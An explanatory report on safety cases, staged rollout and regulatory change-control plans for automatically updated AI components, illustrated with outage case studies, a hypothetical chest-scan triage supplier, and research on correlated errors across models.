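# Safety cases and staged rollout for automatically updated AI components

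## What gets updated, who updates it, and what a safety case is

Safety cases and staged rollout are two ways to control the risk from AI software that changes automatically after an organisation starts using it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Staged rollout means releasing a new version to progressively larger groups and checking it before each expansion. Safety cases come from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, while staged rollout comes from ordinary software engineering. AI suppliers have reason to use both because one faulty version can reach thousands of organisations at about the same time.

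An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour depends on a trained model. Examples include a filter that looks for malicious messages in a company's mail, a program that sorts a hospital's scans by urgency, and a language model that a bank's help desk reaches over the internet. The provider is the organisation that produces and sends updates to the component. An operator is an organisation that receives the updates and uses the component in its own work. Many operators usually depend on one provider, and they often have little say over when a new version arrives.

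### The parts that can change

Updates often leave the model as it is and change something around it. A provider can alter the weights, the feature file, the thresholds, the prompts, the default settings or the serving software, and any of these changes can affect what the component does.

The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. New weights usually improve average performance but rarely improve every case. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of one commercial product, Transpara, on the same 117,709 breast-screening examinations from Norway. The product scores each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. Of the 737 cancers that screening had found, the older version gave the top score to 642 and the newer one to 689. Between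 versions, 58 cancers rose to the top score and 11 dropped out of it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had independently recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Engineers call such a loss a regression, meaning something the old version did acceptably and the new version does worse. Totals can hide regressions. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, 90 had the top score under the old version and 89 under the new, but 23 had risen to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it.

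A feature file matters most in components such as threat filters, where the model reads a list of measurements taken from traffic rather than raw traffic. These might include the age of a web address or the number of requests a visitor makes each minute. The file defines that list, and a provider may refresh it many times a day as attackers change their methods. If a new file specifies requests per hour instead of per minute, the same weights receive numbers about sixty times as large, and the model starts to mistake ordinary visitors for attackers.

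A threshold is the score above which the component acts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography model at two London screening services, in which the model did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold on scans from 2016, and they ran the trial in 2023. The model flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The model still ranked scans from less to more suspicious as well as it had in earlier tests, so only the threshold was wrong for the new setting.

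Sometimes the operator, not the provider, sets this threshold. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes the reading time that AI saves to where the operator sets the threshold, not to the technology itself. One threshold may not suit all of a single operator's equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, giving each of three scanner types its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

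Language models add two more parts, the system prompt and the default settings. A system prompt is standing text that the provider places before whatever the user types. On April 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the answers less wordy. Anthropic reported that the line, together with other prompt changes, made the code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers from high to medium. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users complained that the product had become less intelligent, and the company restored the old setting in April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces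 Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

The last component is the serving software, which loads the model, passes requests to it and returns its answers. Bugs in this software can make the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of intermittently poor answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. At first, the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

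A change to any of these parts can look like no change to the operator. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. They found a problem they call the "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which a provider updates its model and an agent built on it plans and uses its tools differently, although the team that built the agent has not changed its code, prompts or tools.

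### From build to installation

The rest of this report uses an invented example, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. A company supplies 500 hospitals in 12 countries with a model that ranks chest scans by urgency, so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. The company updates the model every week. Each hospital has 400 scans a day, 20 of them urgent, which makes 10,000 urgent scans a day across all the hospitals. The current version misses 1% of these, meaning that it places them among the routine scans and radiologists read them late.

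A 1 per cent miss rate on 10,000 urgent scans means 100 missed cases a day. A single hospital with 20 urgent scans a day has about one miss every five days. If a bad update doubled the rate, that hospital would have about two misses every five days, and few departments would notice the change.

The update pipeline is the series of automated steps that carries a new version from the provider to the hospitals. First, the provider's engineers retrain the model on recent scans, and the build system packages the new weights with the feature definitions, the threshold, the settings and the serving software as one numbered version. The pipeline then tests the version by running it on stored scans with known diagnoses and comparing the results with set limits. If the version passes, the pipeline signs it by attaching a cryptographic mark, which a hospital's computer can use to check that the file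 came from the provider and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the version works, so a faulty update with a valid signature will install normally.

The provider then puts the version on servers that the hospitals' computers check periodically. Each computer downloads the file, verifies the signature, loads the new model and begins to send it scans. With a hosted component, the model runs on the provider's own machines, so the operator installs nothing and all users get the update as soon as the provider switches versions.

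A company can also have more than one role. If the scan company used another firm's hosted language model to write the short note beside each scan, it would be a provider to the hospitals and an operator in relation to that firm. A hospital could then receive a change from a supplier it has never heard of.

In a staged rollout, the scan company might send a new version to five hospitals, then to fifty, then to all 500, stopping to check the results each time. The first five hospitals are the canary group, the small group of real users or machines that receives the version first. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a fault.

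*Statement 35* of the Australian government's guidance on AI systems requires agencies to release new versions in phases, for example to a subset of users first. The checks before release must cover the code, model and data together. The government also expects agencies to understand what automatic model updates would do in live use and what options they have to turn them off, which concerns the operator as much as the provider.

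### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a hospital asks the scan company why it should accept this week's version. The company could send a folder of test results, but a folder of results leaves the hospital to work out what they prove. A safety case supplies the missing reasoning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use the common division into three parts. A claim is a statement, true or false, about some property of the system. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. The argument is the rule that connects them and explains why the evidence gives grounds for believing the claim. For the scan model, the smallest possible case might run:

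- Claim: this version misses no more than 1% of urgent chest scans at the hospitals that use it.
- Argument: the test scans come from the same kinds of patients and scanners as the hospitals' own, so the miss rate in the test is a fair guide to the miss rate in use.
- Evidence: in a test on 20,000 urgent scans with confirmed diagnoses, the version missed 160, or 0.8%.

A real safety case would have many claims, branching into smaller ones, but even three lines are enough to show which claim to question. A reader can accept the figure of 160 and still doubt the second line, because Kelly and colleagues' study found that the same mammography model flagged 6.3% of women on one manufacturer's older scanner and 10.9% on its newer one. Writing out the argument lets a hospital that has just bought new scanners see that it should ask whether the test set included any like them.

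Safety cases developed in response to accidents, most of them British. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (NEI Magazine, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry to 1965. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the idea's spread to other industries. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. By 1984 British regulations, under a European directive, required manufacturers to write down how a major accident could happen at their sites and what they were doing to prevent it. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform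 killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations to that effect followed in 1992, as described in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 1995).

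In all these industries, the company that runs the plant writes the safety case and an independent regulator challenges it. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, explains that the company writes it because whoever creates a risk should manage it, and because only the company knows the installation well enough. He thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, one offshore operator noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

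With AI components this knowledge is divided. The scan company knows how it trained the model, and each hospital knows its own scanners, patients and working habits. A case written by either alone will probably have gaps, as the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft did. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the military had left the safety case entirely to the manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base took no part in it, and very few knew that it existed. The case did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", though he still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.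 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now lists Nimrod's failings in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, and expects the people who will use a case to help prepare it.

### Why AI components strain the method

The classical safety case assumes a stable design. Engineers write a specification, work out how each part could fail, and show that the design copes with those failures. Lee and colleagues observe that this justification largely holds until the next design change. The scan model undergoes such a change at least once a week.

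The frequency of updates is perhaps less of a difficulty than the lack of a specification. Nobody writes down which patterns of grey in a chest scan mean a collapsed lung. The model learns them in training, and the provider tests it afterwards to find out what it can and cannot do. An engineer can often explain why a valve will hold at a given pressure, but the provider can mostly say only that its model has done well on the scans it has been given so far.

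Feakins and colleagues object to resting a safety case on that kind of evidence. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test flights did not end in crashes. Their objection concerns safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, but it also applies to a weekly scan update, and it seems right as far as it goes. Besides the final test score, the provider can cite how it chose the training scans, how it limits what each update may change, and how quickly it can withdraw a bad version. Such arguments narrow the gap but do not close it, because even with carefully chosen training data, no one can know in advance which scans the new weights will get wrong.

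The other strain is that a system's behaviour can change even when its code does not. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas the owner of an AI system often depends on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. Even a frozen model can stop performing as its evidence showed when a hospital replaces its scanners or begins to see different patients. In the London trial, Kelly and colleagues found it hard to tell a real change in the model's accuracy from chance, because cancers were rare and the mix of women attending varied so much from week to week.

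Tests before release may miss a fault too. When users first complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The scan company can get some of the evidence for this week's version only from hospitals already running it.

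## Working out how far a faulty update could spread

Since tests before release can miss a fault, a provider that updates its model every week will probably release a bad version eventually. The provider therefore needs to estimate in advance how many organisations a bad version would harm, how quickly, and through which connections. Engineers sometimes call the extent of this harm the blast radius of a change.

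A fault can spread by four routes. Every operator may install the same faulty version and fail at the same time. Services that need the component's answers may stop when it stops. Work from failed machines may move to healthy ones and overload them. Or the component may keep running and give wrong answers, which other organisations use in their own decisions or copy into their training data. A precaution against one route may not protect against another. Staged rollout, for example, limits how many hospitals install a bad version at once, but it cannot recall a wrong answer that a hospital has already passed on.

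### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score every request for signs that it comes from a program and not a person. Website owners write rules that block requests with bad scores. On 18 November 2025, a fault in this component stopped much of the traffic through the network. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account the same day.

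Cloudflare rebuilds the model's feature file every five minutes with a database query and sends each new file to every machine in its network. The software that reads the file reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit seemed high enough.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure and reliable. The change let database accounts see the details of a second, underlying set of tables as well as the ones they normally used. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which set to use. It now returned columns from both sets, so the file listed features more than once and grew past 200 entries. Nobody had changed the model, and the permission change did what the engineers intended.

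The effect on customers depended on which proxy they used. The proxy is the program that every request passes through, and Cloudflare was moving customers from an old one to a new one. The new proxy had no code to handle too many features, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while customers whose rules did not use it were unaffected.

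Errors began at 11:20 according to the main text of Cloudflare's account, or at 11:28 according to its timeline. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 and engineers started investigating a minute later, but they did not identify the feature file as the trigger until about 13:37.

Part of the delay came from Cloudflare applying the permission change gradually across the database cluster. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the cluster. If queries were spread evenly, about one file in four would be bad once a quarter of the cluster had the change, but each bad file would still go to the whole network. Cloudflare's network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Internal errors rarely cause this pattern, and the team suspected a very large attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, also went down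 by coincidence, and some of the team took this as further evidence of an attacker. The failures became constant only when every part of the database had the change.

The engineers had released the permission change gradually, as good practice recommends, but the next step in the chain sent its results to everyone at once. The gradual release therefore protected nobody, and it made the fault harder to diagnose. A gradual release limits the spread of a fault only if no later step sends everyone what the early stages produce.

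At 13:05 the engineers reduced the errors by routing Workers KV (a data store) and Access (which controls logins to companies' internal systems) around the new proxy. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new feature files and finished testing an older one, which they then sent to the whole network. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing again, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Workers KV and Access failed only because they depended on the proxy. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, also failed to load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its dashboard's login page, so most customers could not log in to manage their settings. Cloudflare's email filter still delivered mail but lost one source of information about senders, so it detected spam less accurately.

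The fault spread outside Cloudflare by the same route. Within minutes of the start, the monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025) recorded errors from a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watches. The services affected included X, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that used a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have trouble reaching it because of a bot filter that the company had not bought and might not have known about.

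### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, and it frequently sends that software small files describing new patterns of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February, the company had introduced a new type of pattern with 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the program never read that input. The file of 19 July required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's validator, which checks files before release, was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. The program on customers' computers then tried to read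 a 21st input that did not exist.

The CrowdStrike fault was in detection content, which the company describes as behavioural rules separate from the AI models in the same product. It is still a close parallel to the Cloudflare case. Both companies sent out small data files, often and fast, to a program written with a fixed assumption about the files' contents. Cloudflare's program was written for at most 200 features and CrowdStrike's for 20 inputs. Inspecting either file alone might not have exposed the problem, which appeared only when the real program read the file.

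CrowdStrike's case also shows that a record of successful updates can be weak evidence that the next one is safe. Several earlier files of the same type had gone out without trouble, but none of them had used the 21st input, so the company could learn nothing about that input from them. When a provider maps the spread of an update, it should mark anything the update will make the installed software do for the first time.

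Cloudflare owned the failed machines and could replace the file centrally. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had computers that crashed each time they started, before they could download a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update. The scan company from the previous section faces the same risk if its software runs on the hospitals' own computers. If a version ranks scans badly, the company can easily send a replacement over the network, but a version that stops the computer from starting would require a repair visit or a long telephone call for each of 500 hospitals.

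### How load moves onto healthy machines

Suppose ten servers run a hosted component and each works at 70% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its requests and rise to about 78%. After two failures the remaining servers are at 88%, and after three they are at 100%. After a fourth, the last six would need to run at 117%, so they cannot keep up. The provider therefore has to account for spare capacity when it tries out a new version. If it puts the version on three of the ten servers and all three crash, the seven healthy servers running the old version have no spare capacity left.

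Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 followed this pattern on a large scale. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an update in July introduced the defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* includes the company's denial that AI was the cause.

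Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the gateway servers that handle email, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination is normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect, which made servers under heavy load stop responding. Automatic systems then sent the traffic to servers that still looked healthy, but those had the same defect and failed too. Constantin reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

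Restarting the servers did not help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back (The Straits Times, *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*, 2026). Many customers could not use their email for almost a day. Cloudflare had faced a milder version of this problem a year earlier. After it restored the feature file, automatic retries and a backlog of login attempts slowed its dashboard for another 50 minutes.

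A faulty update can also overload staff. For example, a new version of the scan model might mark 100 of a hospital's 400 daily scans as urgent when only 20 are. It could catch every urgent case and do very well on a test that counts only misses, but the 20 patients who need a fast answer would be in a queue five times as long as it should be. If all 500 hospitals have the same version, no hospital will have a neighbour with radiologists to spare.

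### When wrong answers reach other organisations

A wrong answer can do damage without any visible failure. Cloudflare's old proxy returned a wrong score, and customers' rules, working as designed, blocked real visitors. An organisation that receives a plausible but wrong score doesn't get the error counts that a crash produces and that somebody may be watching.

A scan's urgency label can travel in the same way. A hospital may send the label with a patient it transfers, and the receiving hospital may plan its day around it. The label may also stay in the patient's record, and another company may later train a model on thousands of those records. If a bad version raises the miss rate from 1% to 2% at all 500 hospitals, it produces 100 additional missed cases a day, or 700 in a week. Rollback prevents more of these errors, but the 700 labels that wrongly mark urgent scans as routine remain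 wherever the hospitals have sent them. To find them, the hospitals need a version number on every label and a record of who received it.

A faulty update to a language model can spread directly to other models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that developers use one model to filter another's training text, supply its reward signals and grade its test answers. A faulty update to the grading model could then affect another company's product months later, and its operators would see no connection.

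*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured one way this happens. The study graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. A provider that tests its updates with another firm's model may therefore bring that model's mistakes into its own safety case. The experiment shows that errors can spread this way, but it did not trace a real faulty update, so the size of the risk in practice is much less certain than for crashes.

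### Drawing the map before a release

The scan company can begin its map with the parts of the component listed in the previous section. It then has to add whatever those parts depend on, including databases, account permissions and any model it rents from another firm. Cloudflare's fault started in one of these dependencies, with a change that did not look like an update to an AI component.

From each item the company works forward, asking what uses it next, until it reaches a person who acts on the result or a record that keeps it. At every connection it asks what the next step would do if the input were missing, late, too large or wrong. It should look hardest for any step that takes one result and sends it to everyone. A map for the weekly scan update might include these entries:

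| Route | Possible fault | Whom it reaches | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version everywhere | New weights miss 2% of urgent scans instead of 1% | All 500 hospitals, with 100 more missed cases a day | How many hospitals have the version |
| Dependent services | The program crashes on files from a new type of scanner | Hospitals with that scanner, and any software there that waits for the ranking | Whether that software can work without a ranking |
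| Load | The version marks 100 scans a day as urgent at each hospital | Radiologists, and patients whose scans really are urgent | Spare reading time |
| Outputs used elsewhere | An urgent scan keeps the label "routine" in the patient's record | Other hospitals, and companies that train on the records | Whether the label carries a version number |

The company can estimate the harm from the first of these faults by multiplying the number of hospitals that have the version by the urgent scans per hospital per day, the increase in the miss rate, and the days until somebody stops the release. If all 500 hospitals have it and it takes a week to stop the release, that is 500 × 20 × 0.01 × 7, or 700 extra missed cases. For a canary group of five hospitals, it is 7. The number of days is the least certain input, since no single hospital is likely to notice its extra misses.

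The company cannot draw the whole map alone, because only the hospital knows whether its reading list stops when the ranking stops, or which neighbouring clinics rely on the label. Even with the hospital's help, the map will probably miss some connections. Cloudflare's engineers knew their system well, but the connection that failed was an old assumption about what a database query would return. A map with no path between two services is therefore weak evidence that a fault cannot pass between them. The company can find some of the missing connections by feeding a test copy of the system an empty file, a doubled file and a late file and seeing what breaks.

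### What a shared supplier does to the odds

Suppose each of the 500 hospitals has a 1% chance each week of receiving a bad version. On average, five hospitals a week will receive one, whether or not they share a supplier, because the average depends only on each hospital's own chance. Sharing a supplier changes how these cases are distributed across weeks.

If every hospital had its own supplier and the suppliers failed independently, the number of hospitals with a bad version each week would have a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2. Between one and nine hospitals would have a bad version in about 96% of weeks, and 15 or more would have one about once in 5,000 weeks, or roughly once a century.

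If all 500 hospitals share one supplier, they all fail in one week out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other 99. The number of hospitals failing per week has a standard deviation of about 50. Over a year, the chance of at least one week in which they all fail is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning simultaneous failures with a single origin.

The same average number of failures can cause very different amounts of harm. If five hospitals lose the model, they can borrow radiologists from their neighbours, and the supplier's engineers can call each of them the same morning, but neither is possible with 500. A single large supplier can, however, afford better testing than 500 small ones. If that testing cut its weekly chance of a bad version to 0.2%, the average would fall from five hospitals to one, and all 500 would fail together about once in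 ten years. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse 500 simultaneous failures are than 500 scattered ones. It might be worthwhile for a tool that speeds up reading scans, but probably not for one that hospitals cannot work without.

Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two hospitals, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for a single shared supplier, the variance of the weekly total (the square of the standard deviation) is

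n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of hospitals and p is each one's chance of a bad version. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 5.4, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 16. With hundreds of operators, weak connections add up. Separate suppliers may rent the same cloud servers, use the same open-source library or build on the same language model, and any of these can give them a bad week together.

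If five suppliers each serve 100 of the hospitals, at least one group fails in about 5% of weeks. That is more often than with a single supplier, but a typical failure affects 100 hospitals instead of 500. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same week is one in ten billion. A buyer should not believe that last number, because it depends entirely on the suppliers being independent.

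### Do different models make different mistakes?

When a hospital buys a second model to check the first, it also matters whether the two models make errors independently. Even if the suppliers never release a bad version in the same week, their models may miss the same scans. Researchers have studied this mostly in language models, and have usually found that the models share far more errors than chance would produce.

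Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer on 42% of these questions, compared with 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In a second set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

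Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and good models may both give it without having anything else in common, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the hospital would be little better off, because a scan that misleads both models still goes to the back of the queue.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In a related simulation, the firms made their best hires when they used the latest model from each AI company, although those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. Greater accuracy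 outweighed the loss of variety, so choosing a worse model because it is different can be a mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the value of a second model. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 models on judging whether claims were true, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a different type of classifier. The researchers conclude that choosing a checker from another family does little to remove shared errors.

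That conclusion may not carry over to a component with a low error rate. Suppose two scan models each miss 1% of the 10,000 urgent scans a day. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same scan only once a day. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss about 37, and with 0.26, about 27. When errors are this rare, the first term of the formula is close to zero and nearly all the shared misses come from the correlation, so a second model that differs more from the first is worth having. It would catch about 73 of the first model's 100 misses, whereas a hospital that assumed independence would expect it to catch 99. The correlations come from language models, not scan models, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

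Studies of AI-written software also suggest that separately written programs tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a classic test of whether such programs fail independently. It found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs that AI agents wrote to one specification, where independence predicted about 115. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 224 problems and twelve models, found that mixing models only partly reduced shared failures. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

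Running more copies of one model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Results for models from different companies vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. The measure itself probably accounts for part of the correlation, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will be wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen, however they reached that number. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on 500 calculation problems. *Response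 drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

These studies used different versions, tasks and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. They do suggest that a measurement of how different two models are can't be relied on for a new task. A hospital that wants a second scan model as a safeguard can test the pair by running both on its own past scans with confirmed diagnoses and counting the urgent cases that both miss. It would need to repeat the count after an update to either model, since new weights can make the two models' mistakes more alike even as each becomes more accurate.

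## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

The scan company releases about 52 versions a year, and someone has to decide how many a regulator should examine before hospitals receive them. A regulator could approve each version separately, approve a range of changes in advance, or approve only the company's process for making updates and leave the versions themselves to the company. A hospital faces much the same choice when it negotiates a contract with the company.

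### Versions, ranges and processes

If a regulator approves every version, someone outside the company can object before it reaches a patient, and may notice a problem that nobody thought to list. But review takes time, and the delay can also do harm. Suppose a new version would cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.8% and the review takes 90 days. Across the 500 hospitals, radiologists would read 20 more urgent scans late each day than they would with the new version, or 1,800 by the end of the review. By then, twelve newer versions would be waiting. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of surgeons, warns of such bottlenecks. The company might respond by saving up its changes for a few large releases, which would make a fault harder to trace. A reviewer also depends mostly on the company's own test results, so a fault those tests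 miss will often get past the review.

Regulators can avoid the delay of reviewing each update by approving the company's process instead. The regulator checks how the company collects data, tests versions and handles complaints, and trusts it with the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried something like this in its Pre-Cert pilot. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* calls this approach organisation-based. Many countries also certify car makers' systems for managing software updates. A company can build part of such a process into its update pipeline. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe pipelines that encode safety requirements as machine-readable rules and automatically block any version that fails them.

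The drawback of process approval is that no outsider checks what a particular version does. CrowdStrike's own validator passed the file that crashed its customers' computers. Evidence on automatic checks for AI updates is also limited. In the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, many researchers proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic working conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, would make any approval depend on continued retesting, at intervals or after particular events. That would make process approval safer, although an update might cause harm before the retest.

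Approving a range of changes lies between these two. In a single review, the regulator examines which changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. This seems the best choice for the weekly scan update, because the company repeatedly makes the same kind of change and can describe it in advance. It would suit a product much less well if its next change were unpredictable.

### How FDA's plans work

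FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan states which future changes a company may make without new approval and how it will test each one. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts that the 2024 edition set out in detail.

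Without a plan, a company must generally file a new marketing submission with FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It only has to record lesser changes. A plan covers changes that would otherwise need a submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once FDA has authorised the plan, the company does not have to apply again for each covered change.

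The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make and the reason for it. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company also states how often it expects to make updates, whether each one is automatic or involves people, and whether every hospital will have the same version. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but suggests that companies set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency early.

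The modification protocol describes how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release updates. The company sets its pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails, the company records the failure and does not make the change. It may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

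In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the original device with a version modified by each change alone, then explains how the changes affect one another and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it cannot settle its objections to the plan, it may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. The guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device it sells will generally be adulterated and misbranded under US law, and FDA may seize it. Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission.

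### What falls outside a plan

A change falls inside the plan only if the company described it there and follows the method it promised. One of FDA's hypothetical examples is very close to the scan model. The software reads chest X-rays and moves those that probably show a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and extend it to new X-ray machines if it performs equally well on them. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train a model that finds collapsed lungs. The new function works as well as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not mention it.

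Another example is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains its model under the plan and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer cannot add prediction to the device's stated uses without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the company tests it. In a third example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software in a way its plan allows, but has to test it against a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the right answer was. FDA would require a new submission. Without this rule, a company could get almost any version to pass by changing how it decides which answers are right.

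A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions a device is for would be too hard to judge in advance. A plan can include new makes of scanner if the company specifies them.

### Plans in use

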